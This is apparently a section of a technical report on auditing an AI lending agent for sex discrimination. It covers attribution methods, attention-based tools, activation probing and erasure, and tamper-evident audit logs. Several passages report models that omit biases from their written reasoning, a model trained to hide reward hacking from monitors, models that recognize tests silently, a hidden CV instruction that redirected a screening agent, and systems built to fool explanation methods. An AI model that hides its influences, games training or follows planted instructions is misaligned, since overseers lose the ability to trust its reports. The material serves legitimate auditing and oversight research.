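Shapley values can also be identical for agents that behave differently. Suppose one agent refuses an applicant if either the form or the letter shows that she is a woman, and another refuses her only if both do. Each agent approves her if neither does:

| | Either sign is enough | Both signs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |
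| Effect of deleting the title and name alone | none | refusal becomes approval |

The Shapley values can't tell a lender whether deleting the title and name would have changed Bennett's decision.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) about methods whose scores add up to the total change in the output and combine linearly across models, as Shapley values do. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in one input. A tester with a specific question can do better by running the model repeatedly with that input changed. Xu and colleagues later proved results about particular signals in language models, including gradients and attention.

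### Gradients and confident decisions

A tester with access to the model's internals can avoid most of these extra runs by using gradients. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the decision changes as those numbers change. A large gradient for "Ms." means that a tiny change to its embedding would noticeably change that log-probability.

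The trouble is that gradients shrink when the model is confident. Suppose the model chooses between "refuse" and "approve", and let *z* be the difference between their scores. The probability of refusal is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p.

The gradient for any span of the input contains this factor. At p = 0.99 the factor equals 0.01, which makes the gradient a hundred times smaller. Fisher information, which averages the squared gradient over all the outputs the model might have produced, shrinks in a similar way. With two options it contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the options are equally likely and about 0.01 when p = 0.99.

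Such confidence is common. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the probability left for all other tokens averaged less than 1%.

The title can decide the outcome even when its gradient is almost zero. In an example adapted from one of Xu and colleagues' proofs, *u* is 1 for "Ms." and −1 for "Mr.", and z = 20u. The agent refuses nearly every "Ms." and approves nearly every "Mr.". For a "Ms.", the gradient with respect to *u* is 20 × (1 − p), or about 0.00000004. A tiny change in *u* barely affects the decision, but changing the title moves *u* from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision.

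### GIF

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, turned this kind of sensitivity into a measure of information flow. They imagine adding a small amount of random noise, *U*, to a span's embedding and then sampling the next token, *Y*. The flow is the mutual information between them, which is how much the token reveals about the noise:

I(U; Y) = H(average token probabilities) − average of H(token probabilities).

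*H* measures uncertainty, and both averages are over the noise. If the noise never affects the token probabilities, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero.

Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use an upper bound based on Fisher information:

GIF = ½ log det(1 + τM).

Here τ is the variance of the noise, *M* is a matrix measuring how strongly noise in each direction shifts the token probabilities, and 1 is the identity matrix. In one example, an agent screening job applicants followed an instruction, hidden in a CV, to recommend the candidate. GIF attributed 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

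Štorek and colleagues proved with the Lean proof checker that GIF is "locally sound". This means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches zero,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee covers only very small changes to an embedding, while replacing "Ms." with "Mr." is a large one. It also gives no figure for the error at any particular noise level. And it concerns one token at a time, so it does not by itself cover an agent that writes notes, calls tools and then decides.

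GIF can miss a strong influence, as the agent with z = 20u shows. With τ = 0.01, GIF for a "Ms." is about 6 billionths of a bit. But if half of the applicants are women, the agent's decisions reveal almost all of the one bit of information in each applicant's title.

Štorek and colleagues say GIF can certify zero flow. In their example, an agent turned private notes into a public comment and left out a home address, and GIF gave the address a score of zero. This score is good evidence that small changes to the address would not have affected the comment. But a lender can't treat a near-zero score for "Ms." as proof that "Mr." would have received the same decision. Xu and colleagues' tests show that this is also a problem in practice. On the most confident fifth of outputs, even a version of GIF they had strengthened had an AUROC of 62.5% to 75.3%, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for their own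 tool.

### Attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token's position and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads let a position use information from earlier ones. A head gives the available positions weights that add up to 1 and passes on a weighted sum of what those positions contain. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention.

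Xu and colleagues used this structure to prove that, to first order (that is, for tiny changes), a span can affect the output only through attention. If no chain of attention leads from the title to the decision, a tiny change to the title's embedding can't affect the decision. They checked this and their other results in Lean. The proof does not fully cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with another mechanism that also moves information between positions.

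In practice, the theorem will rarely rule out a title's influence, because attention heads give every span at least a little weight. The lender would have to judge whether a small weight is small enough to ignore, and Xu and colleagues proved that no weight above zero is. The content of a span helps determine how much attention it gets. A head could give "Mr." a weight of 2 in a billion but give "Ms." nearly all of its weight and then trigger a refusal. In a man's run, the title would appear to be ignored, although changing it would reverse the decision. This resembles the leak in CaMeL, where the tracker missed the effect of a step that the program had skipped.

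The proof shows that such heads can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. In 11,746 cases in which Qwen3-8B's output used a span, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads always gave the span a weight of 1% or more.

Heavy attention to a span of the input also does not prove that the span influenced the decision. An attention head can put most of its weight on a span and pass on nothing that affects the output, or another head can cancel what it passes on.

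An earlier tool, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also used attention to decide which labels an output should keep. It multiplies attention weights by gradients and uses a small trained network to predict which parts of the context an agent's next step depends on. The network was right 81% of the time on test data. RTBAS then masks any text more restricted than the parts predicted to be relevant and reruns the model. In 37 tests involving private data, it failed to request a necessary confirmation in four and requested an unnecessary one in six.

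Zhong and colleagues argue that the network's mistakes can't compromise security, because the final run never receives the masked text. But the network selects what to mask after processing the full text, so the selection could differ between women and men, as it could in the system by Siddiqui and colleagues.

### Sightline

Sightline, Xu and colleagues' tool, learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that a model used a span:

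1. Run a model once over the recorded input and output.
2. Record how much attention each head paid to each span while the model produced the output.
3. Combine these figures into one score, using weights learned from labeled examples.
4. Report the span as used if its score reaches a threshold, and clear it otherwise.

Some of the learned weights are negative, so more attention from certain heads lowers the score. Xu and colleagues proved that if a score never falls as attention rises, it can't always separate the spans a model used from those it merely attended to.

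Sightline was tested on model calls from 2,103 groups of open-source software projects that it had not been trained on. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the spans that the model had used to produce its output, Sightline correctly identified 43.9% to 65.6% of the unused spans, depending on the model. The best rival method for each model identified 22.4% to 37.7%. In a separate test with a small agent and a looser threshold, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels that cause label creep.

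These results are limited evidence about discrimination, because three language models labeled the examples by reading the input and output and judging whether the output visibly reflected the span. As with NeuroTaint, a small effect of the title would leave no trace in the word "refuse", so the labelers would probably mark the title as unused. A tool trained on such labels might learn to ignore the kind of influence that a lender most needs to find.

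In one experiment that did use interventions, Xu and colleagues took confident outputs and replaced a span of the input with several different values. In 84 cases where the span had been used, the first replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of these cases, compared with 46.4% for the removal method, but still missed about one in five.

If a lender rents its model, Sightline can process the recorded text with a small open model instead. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four small models in turn as closed, and found that on average it was about as accurate as using the closed model itself. The substitution is riskier when checking for bias. If the rented model associates mothers with unreliable earnings and the open one does not, the open model's attention may not reveal the problem.

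### What a 1% miss rate means

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Xu and colleagues drew one used span at random from each of about 1,000 project groups and sorted the spans by score. With 999 groups, the threshold for a 1% miss rate is the tenth-lowest score. If a new group resembles the others, the score of a used span drawn from it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

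This is an average over call sites, the places where a program calls a model. Xu and colleagues note that used spans from the same call site tend to be missed together, so an average of 1% could mean missing nearly all of them at one site in a hundred. A lender's agent might make every loan decision from one call site, and that site could be the one where nearly all used spans are missed.

Suppose that the lender's call site is typical, and that Sightline clears 60% of the decisions that the title did not influence. The results for 10,000 decisions still depend on how many the title did influence:

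| Decisions influenced | Wrongly cleared | Correctly cleared | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5,880 | 3,920 | 198 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 1,200 | 800 | 7,920 |

If Sightline clears Bennett's refusal, the chance that her title influenced it is about 0.03% in the first row (2 of 5,882 cleared decisions) and 6.3% in the second (80 of 1,280), rather than 1%. The lender can't calculate this chance without first estimating how often the title influences decisions, which is what it was trying to find out.

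Sightline's miss rate also varies with confidence. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold to miss 5% of used spans overall in Qwen3-8B's outputs, Sightline missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth. A lender can reduce this unevenness by setting a separate threshold for each confidence level. With separate thresholds, the miss rate stayed below 1% in every fifth, and Sightline still cleared 42.5% to 61.0% of the unused spans.

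A lender could calibrate the method better on its own applications, using only those where repeated runs had shown that the title affected the decision. It would need at least 99 of these for a 1% miss rate, because the method has no usable threshold with fewer and clears no decisions. A lender whose agent seldom uses the title might struggle to find that many.

### Influence through the agent's own notes

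Sex can affect a decision indirectly, through text that the agent writes before deciding. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, studied a model that plays both a proposer and a verifier. The proposer reasons privately and then makes a public statement. The verifier can attend to the statement but not to the private reasoning. Lorup replaced the private reasoning with reasoning from another case, kept the public statement word for word, and measured whether the verifier's recorded response became less likely.

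It became clearly less likely in 23.6% to 39.3% of tests, depending on the model version. The statement's wording had not changed, but the model had attended to the private reasoning while computing its internal numbers for those words. When Lorup also blocked that attention, replacing the reasoning made no difference in any of 13,734 comparisons, as expected if the reasoning had its effect only through that attention.

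Suppose the lending agent reads "Ms." and writes a note, "income may be unstable", before deciding. Even if the decision step can't attend to the title, the model's internal representation of the note may carry information about it. Saving the note as plain text and using it in a new run without the title removes this route, but the note's wording may still depend on the title.

Sightline measures only the direct attention from the output to each span. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a span. In Xu and colleagues' tests, measuring a longer route as well did not make Sightline more accurate. However, those tests covered single model calls, not notes that an agent writes before a decision.

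Lorup also found that replacing text with text of a different length can change the result by itself, because it shifts the position of everything after it. A tester who swaps one letter for another should therefore match their lengths in tokens.

### Models built to fool the test

A dishonest lender could design its system to look fair when someone tries to explain its decisions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with two popular attribution methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods make many altered versions of an application and fit a simple formula to the system's decisions on them. SHAP chooses the formula so that its scores approximate Shapley values.

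The altered applications often look unlike real ones. For example, random changes might pair a very low income with a very large mortgage. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognize such cases and built a program with two parts:

decision = biased rule, if the application looks real; harmless rule, otherwise.

In a test on German credit data, the biased rule used only gender and the harmless rule used loan payments relative to income. Decisions for real applicants depended entirely on gender, but neither method flagged gender as important. Researchers were still working on defenses years later (*SHLIME*, 2025).

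These programs were simple classifiers, but a lender could put the same kind of switch in front of a language model. Auditors can make this harder to do by replacing spans of text with realistic alternatives, such as another applicant's sentence about a career break, instead of deleting them or filling them with random values.

Attention-based methods do not need altered applications, so this trick would not work on them. But a head can attend to a span without using it, or depend on a span it barely attends to, so a lender that trains its own model could in principle give it misleading attention patterns.

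### Acting on a score

A high score for a span that reveals sex is a reason to test further, but is not enough to establish discrimination. The sentence in Bennett's letter could score highly for a legitimate reason or a forbidden one. To tell these apart, the lender can replace "maternity leave" with another reason for a break of the same length and see whether the chance of refusal changes.

A low score for a span justifies examining other spans first. It does not show that the agent ignored the span, since a duplicate, a confident decision or an indirect route could have hidden the influence. With a properly calibrated threshold, the lender can state what share of influenced decisions it expects to miss across many similar applications, but not whether any one applicant's decision was influenced. If Bennett disputes her refusal, the lender should rerun her application many times with every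 sign of her sex changed together, however low the scores were.

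## Checking the model's written reasons and internal representations

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the reasoning in the file on Laura Bennett's refusal mentions only her income and late payments. The lender may offer this as evidence that her sex played no part. But the reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may not include everything that affected the decision.

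### Influences that the reasons leave out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for factors that change models' decisions without appearing in the models' written reasons. A factor counts if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the matched pairs whose decisions differ.

Their software finds such factors automatically:

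1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and show a language model three from each group.
2. Ask it which details might affect a decision, without showing it any decisions.
3. Write two versions of each application, one that strengthens a detail and one that removes it.
4. Discard details whose two versions also differ in other ways. This step removed 42% of the candidates.
5. Run the model under test on a small sample of pairs. Drop any detail that it often cites or that seems to have no effect.
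6. Enlarge the sample until the remaining details pass a strict significance test or the applications run out.

The team tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and lending. In the lending test, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three models favored applicants who seemed proficient in English, and English proficiency could act as a proxy for national origin.

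Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as acceptable in the other. When religion changed the decision, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

At that rate, a model's silence about an attribute is very weak evidence that the attribute had no influence. Suppose an attribute influences 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the model cites it in 12 of those and in none of the others. The attribute still influenced 88 of the 988 decisions where the model didn't mention it, so silence lowers the chance of influence only from 10% to 8.9%. Silence could be somewhat stronger evidence than this, because random sampling causes some of the flips, and there is no reason for the model to cite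 religion in those.

Even when the written reasons mention a sensitive attribute, they don't show whether it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up demographic details, and in lending it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", but a reader can't tell from the disclaimer whether that is true. The model can also cite a proxy for the attribute. If it assumes that mothers have unreliable earnings, it might give Bennett only "unstable income" as the reason.

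Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to apply 40 biases secretly, and the software found 34 of them. The software can find only biases that the language model in step 2 proposes. The effect sizes are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of the reported biases included zero. The strict test discards borderline results, which is a good reason to treat the number of biases as a minimum. The team describes its effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but effects that pass a strict test tend to be overestimated.

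### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

Some earlier studies had found that a simple instruction could remove race and gender bias from hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt resembled a real hiring task. They gave models real résumés under names that signaled race and sex, along with one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

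With a simple prompt, the models had almost no gap in interview rates. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the prompt still included the instructions against bias. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points.

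The gaps depended on details of the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. These are the results by race for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt, yes-or-no answer | close to zero |
| Details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | none measurable |
| The same, but accepting only the top 10% | the gap returned |

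Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture included phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their results don't predict which groups a current lending model would favor. A lender whose agent favored women would still be using sex as a factor in its decisions.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in the conditions with significant gaps. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

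### Training a model to sound unbiased

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives lenders a reason not to try to fix the problem by penalizing the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions sex. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, in which the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning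 shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

This was one small run, separate from any production model, and it concerned shortcuts rather than discrimination. But a model could similarly learn to leave sex out of its reasons while still using it in its decisions.

### Finding sex in the activations

A tester with access to the model's weights can look at its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. To find how the activations represent an applicant's sex, the tester runs the model on many applications, averages the activations separately for women and men, and subtracts the men's average from the women's. The result is a list of numbers called a direction, which points from "man" to "woman". To find an application's position along this direction, the tester multiplies each of its activations by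 the matching number in the list and adds up the results.

A probe is a small predictor that a tester trains to read an attribute from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cutoff. The tester should check the probe on applicants who were not in its training data, as with a predictor trained on redacted text.

Newer tools describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in text and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both models score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The descriptions can reveal a user's gender when the context only hints at it, so they could help a lender discover that its model had inferred Bennett's sex from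 a redacted letter. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a tester should confirm a description in another way before relying on it.

### From "represented" to "used"

A probe may identify sex in nearly every application because each form includes a title, such as Mr or Ms. The model can represent the title without using it in the decision. To find out whether the title affected the decision, a tester has to change the activations that represent it and see whether the decision changes.

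One method is activation patching:

1. Run the application with "Ms." and save the activations.
2. Run it with "Mr." and save those too.
3. Run the "Ms." version again, but replace some of its activations with those from the "Mr." run.
4. Compare the chance of refusal with and without the replacement.

Replacing the activations of every token at one layer teaches the tester little, because the next token's probabilities then come out exactly as in the "Mr." run. It is more informative to replace one part, such as the position along the sex direction. In this invented example, a probe can't distinguish two agents that patching separates:

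| | Agent that ignores sex | Agent that uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose sex the probe identifies | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of refusal with "Ms." | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of refusal after the patch | 60% | 45% |

If the decision changes after the patch, that doesn't prove sex influenced it, since any edit to the activations might disturb the model. The tester should therefore compare the patch's effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. A patch with no effect doesn't rule out influence either, because the model may represent sex in several places. Patching only one of them can miss the influence, just as deleting only Bennett's title can.

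### Setting the attribute to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks used the same idea to reduce bias. They found directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios, then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. Let *v* be an activation, *u* a direction of length 1 and *b* the midpoint. The edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position along the direction. The edit sets that position to *b* for every applicant and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every token at every layer.

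In four open models, this reduced the gaps in the realistic tests to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The directions came from scenarios that signaled race and gender openly, but they also worked when a college affiliation was the only sign of race. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Setting the directions to the midpoint lowered Mistral Small 24B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. Removing the directions entirely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only Black and White candidates and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. A lender that rents its model usually can't make such edits, because they require access to the model's internals.

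### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for an edit that is guaranteed to make the covariance between the edited activations and the attribute exactly zero. If the attribute has two groups, such as women and men, both groups then have the same average activation. Among all edits of the same mathematical form that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change.

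The guarantee is that no linear predictor can then do better than one that gives everyone the same score. This holds for any convex measure of error, such as squared error, where the error at an average score is never more than the average error. A linear predictor's average score, *s*, must be the same for both groups, because their average activations are the same. Its error *L* therefore satisfies

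average L ≥ Pr[woman] × L(s, woman) + Pr[man] × L(s, man).

The right-hand side is the error from giving everyone the score *s*.

A nonlinear predictor may still recover the attribute. Suppose each applicant's activation has just two numbers, and the lender has eight applicants:

| Applicants | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Three women | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| One woman | (3, −3) | (2, −3) |
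| Four men | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Before the edit, the first number shows each applicant's sex. LEACE sets that number to 2 for all eight applicants. The average activation is now (2, 0) for both women and men, so the guarantee holds. But squaring the second number gives 1 or 9 for the women and 0 for the men, which still separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could make a similar calculation.

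A linear score with a cutoff can still identify most applicants' sex here. The rule "woman if the second number is above 0.5" is right for seven of the eight. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the share of correct answers is not a convex measure of error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. In this example it is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. A lender that reports "linear erasure" should therefore say which measure of error it means.

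The same paper distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each category of a task. Suppose half the women and half the men have had a career break. Along some direction, women with a break could average 1 and men with a break −1, and the reverse could hold for applicants without a break. The overall averages would match, but a linear predictor could still tell women from men among applicants with a break, such as Bennett.

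In practice, the lender estimates the averages from a sample of applicants whose sex it knows, so the guarantee is exact only for that sample. A more precise version of LEACE also uses each new applicant's sex, which US lenders generally may not ask for. Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks the same guarantee because they rescale the difference between the group averages before using it as a direction, and their formula can leave part of that difference in place.

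Stronger methods try to make the activations statistically independent of the attribute, so that no predictor of any kind can recover it. If they succeeded at every point that feeds the decision, women and men would have equal approval rates. But income is correlated with sex, so the lender would lose some of the information it needs about income, which noninterference does not require. A compromise called SPLINCE offers the same linear guarantee as LEACE but keeps the activations' covariance with the outcome of interest, such as repayment.

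### Steering

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tests it on a small transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The two datasets covered urinary tract infections in children and reoffending by criminal defendants, and the protected attribute was race.

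They built counterfactual versions of the records in two ways. One changed only the race field, while the other had a language model adjust any fields it judged race would affect. They computed four steering vectors from the differences in activations between the original and changed records, and tested each vector on both datasets.

Steering reduced the effect of race on the predicted probability by 1.8 to 15.4 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, it increased the effect by 16.5 points. Vectors from records in which only race had changed produced the largest reductions, but they lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points. The other vectors reduced the effect by at most 8.8 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

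Steering is also less direct than setting a value to the midpoint, because adding the same vector to both versions of a record leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer. Any reduction in that difference must come from how the later layers respond, and adding a large vector may make the model less sensitive to its inputs overall. A lender would have to measure the effect again on its own agent. Anderson and colleagues say that their framework "does not certify" that a model is fair.

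### The tools in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how well they will be able to understand neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this holds up, testers may find it easier to locate the parts of a model that respond to "Ms." or "maternity leave", but they would still have to test whether those parts changed a decision.

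Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's announced its own on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason was that models' written reasoning may be becoming less reliable evidence of what they do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

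Anthropic's team now aims to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Before the company released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text to find cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team is mainly concerned with misaligned behavior, such as a model covering up something it was not allowed to do. Success at detecting that behavior doesn't establish that the tools can detect a two-point shift in approvals caused by a title.

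*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who expects interpretability to help demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". The same asymmetry applies to Bennett's refusal. If setting the sex direction to a neutral value repeatedly turns her refusal into an approval, and equally large random edits do not, the lender has strong evidence of a problem. If the edit changes nothing, her sex may still have affected the decision through a part of the model the tester did not edit.

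## Assembling evidence that an outside auditor can check

A blind run can guarantee that the title on Laura Bennett's form did not affect the decision to refuse her application, and a matched-pair test can put an upper bound on how often other signs of an applicant's sex change a decision. But an outsider has no reason to believe either result unless the lender can show what the agent received and did. The lender has to save enough about each decision for an auditor to repeat it, and state a claim that the records could disprove.

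### What to record for each decision

| What the lender saves | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | Run the same model |
| Full context of every model call | Search it for titles, names and pronouns |
| Original inputs, stored separately | Redo the redaction and compare the results |
| Labels, redactions and default values | Check that every applicant got the same treatment |
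| Random seed and sampling settings | Repeat the sampling |
| Every tool request and reply | Replay the run without contacting the credit bureau |
| Versions of the agent's code, instructions, server software and hardware | Rebuild the agent |
| Final output and the action taken | Confirm that the lender acted on the blind run |

The original inputs need to be stored where the agent can't read them, because a log that mixed them with the redacted contexts could expose the agent to "Ms." in a later run.

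A lender that runs the model on its own servers with reproducible inference can let the auditor repeat a decision exactly. If the lender rents the model, the auditor can still search the contexts and check the redactions, but can only estimate the chance of refusal by calling the model repeatedly, and only until the provider retires it. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, and a provider could retire a model sooner than that.

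Few agents produce records of this quality today. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. The consultancy noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes logs as the level of proof available in production, and notes that Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, does not log model calls by default.

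Wang and colleagues also separate the evidence that supports a decision from the steps that influenced it. Bennett's late payments might justify a refusal even if the agent refused her because of her leave. A log alone can show only that this justification was available.

### A complete audit of the lending agent

The figures in this audit are illustrative. The lender runs its model on its own servers at temperature zero with reproducible inference, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

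The lender's program replaces the title and first name on each form with a case number, redacts the bureau's reply and loads no notes from earlier conversations. A separate model, the reader, reads the letter and answers four fixed questions about the applicant's income and debts. The model that makes the decision, called the decider, receives those answers instead of the letter.

In June, an auditor tests version 14 of this agent on 1,500 past applications. She writes a female and a male version of each, changing the title, name and pronouns, and replacing "maternity leave" with "paternity leave" or the reverse. Four pairs get different decisions. All four come from the 120 applications that mention parental leave, and the agent refuses only the woman each time. The records show that the difference came from the reader, which output "yes" for the father and "no" for the mother when asked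 whether the applicant's income had recovered.

The lender replaces that question with one about current monthly income, and ordinary code compares the answer with last year's figure. It publishes a commitment to the new version, 15, and puts it into use on July 1. By the end of September, version 15 has decided 12,000 applications, including 960 that mention parental leave. The lender now makes this claim:

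*For the 12,000 applications that version 15 decided from July to September, the title and first name on the form had no effect on the approval, amount or interest rate. Changing the other signs of sex that the auditor tested would have changed the result for at most 0.2% of all applications, and at most 1% of those that mention parental leave.*

The claim depends on several assumptions:

- The redaction code ran before every model call.
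- Nothing outside the recorded context reached either model.
- The auditor's rewritten applications are realistic.
- The agent she tested is the one that made the decisions.

The auditor searches all 12,000 of the decider's contexts for titles, first names and gendered words, and finds none. She then replays 500 decisions and gets the same output each time.

Next she measures how much information about sex remains after the redaction. Her predictor, tested on 600 men and 400 women who had given a title, identifies 56% of each sex from the decider's contexts, compared with 50% from guessing and 99% from the original applications. A search for rare clues finds one pattern, in which income fell for four to six months and then recovered. It appears for 26 of the women and 3 of the men, so 90% of the people who have it are women. The lender keeps this information because past income bears on repayment,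 so it can't claim that no proxy remains.

The matched pairs can't test this pattern either, because both versions of an application have the same income history. The lender has to defend its use of income history separately.

For the final test, the auditor draws 1,500 new applications at random from the 12,000, and another 300 from those that mention parental leave. She can't reuse the June cases, because the lender changed the agent in response to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a certificate carries over to new cases only if the audit data are independent of the model.

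For each of the 1,800 applications, the reader gives the same answers for both versions, so the decider receives the same context both times and no result changes. With no flips, the upper limits on the share of affected applications, at 95% confidence, are 0.2% for all applications and 1% for the parental-leave group. That allows up to 24 affected applications among the 12,000 and about 10 among the 960. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the lender can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

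Bennett gets a more specific answer. The auditor replays her refusal, then reruns the application with the applicant changed to "Mr. Daniel Bennett", who took five months of paternity leave. The reader's answers match those from the original application, and the agent refuses again. The auditor can tell Bennett that these changes made no difference to her application, but not whether a man with her background would have lost the same income.

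Any of these findings would disprove the claim or remove its support:

- One of the decider's contexts contains a title or first name from a form.
- A replay produces a different output from the recorded one.
- The lender sent a decision that has no record, or that differs from the blind run's.
- A new test of 1,500 random applications produces seven or more flips. If the true rate were 0.2% or lower, the chance of that would be about 3%.

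### What to redo after a change

The guarantee about the title and first name survives a change of model, because no model in a blind run receives them. The test results have no such protection:

| What changed | What still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Reader or decider model | The guarantee about the form | Matched pairs, and the leakage test if the new model might pick up more clues |
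| Decider's instructions | The guarantee and the leakage result | Matched pairs |
| A tool or the format of its replies | Nothing, until someone checks the new replies | Labels and redaction, then both tests |
| Redaction code or default value | Nothing | The whole audit |
| Server software or hardware | The guarantee | Replays, and matched pairs if any output differs |

Changing the reader's questions counts as changing the redaction, because it alters what the decider learns from the letter. The lender can rerun old test cases to catch obvious mistakes quickly, but it needs new cases to establish a new statistical limit. It also needs new cases when its applicants change, for example after it starts advertising to new parents.

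### Showing that the audited agent is the deployed one

A dishonest lender could give the auditor a careful agent and use another on customers, or edit its records before the audit. A hash function makes later edits detectable. It turns a file of any length into a short string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string.

To commit to record *n*, the lender adds a random number called a salt and computes

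c(n) = H(salt, record n).

It then links each commitment to the one before:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), c(n)).

If the lender sends the latest *h* to an outside party every evening, it can't alter, delete or insert an earlier record without changing every later value. To let Bennett check her own record, the lender gives her the record and its salt. If records were hashed without a salt, someone who knew the rest of a record could hash both versions to find out whether it contained "Ms." or "Mr."

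The lender can commit to the model's weights, the instructions and the code in the same way before the auditor draws her cases. Auditors can use the method too. Morla and colleagues published a commitment to AgentFairBench's hidden test cases, so that a third party can audit the cases without seeing them.

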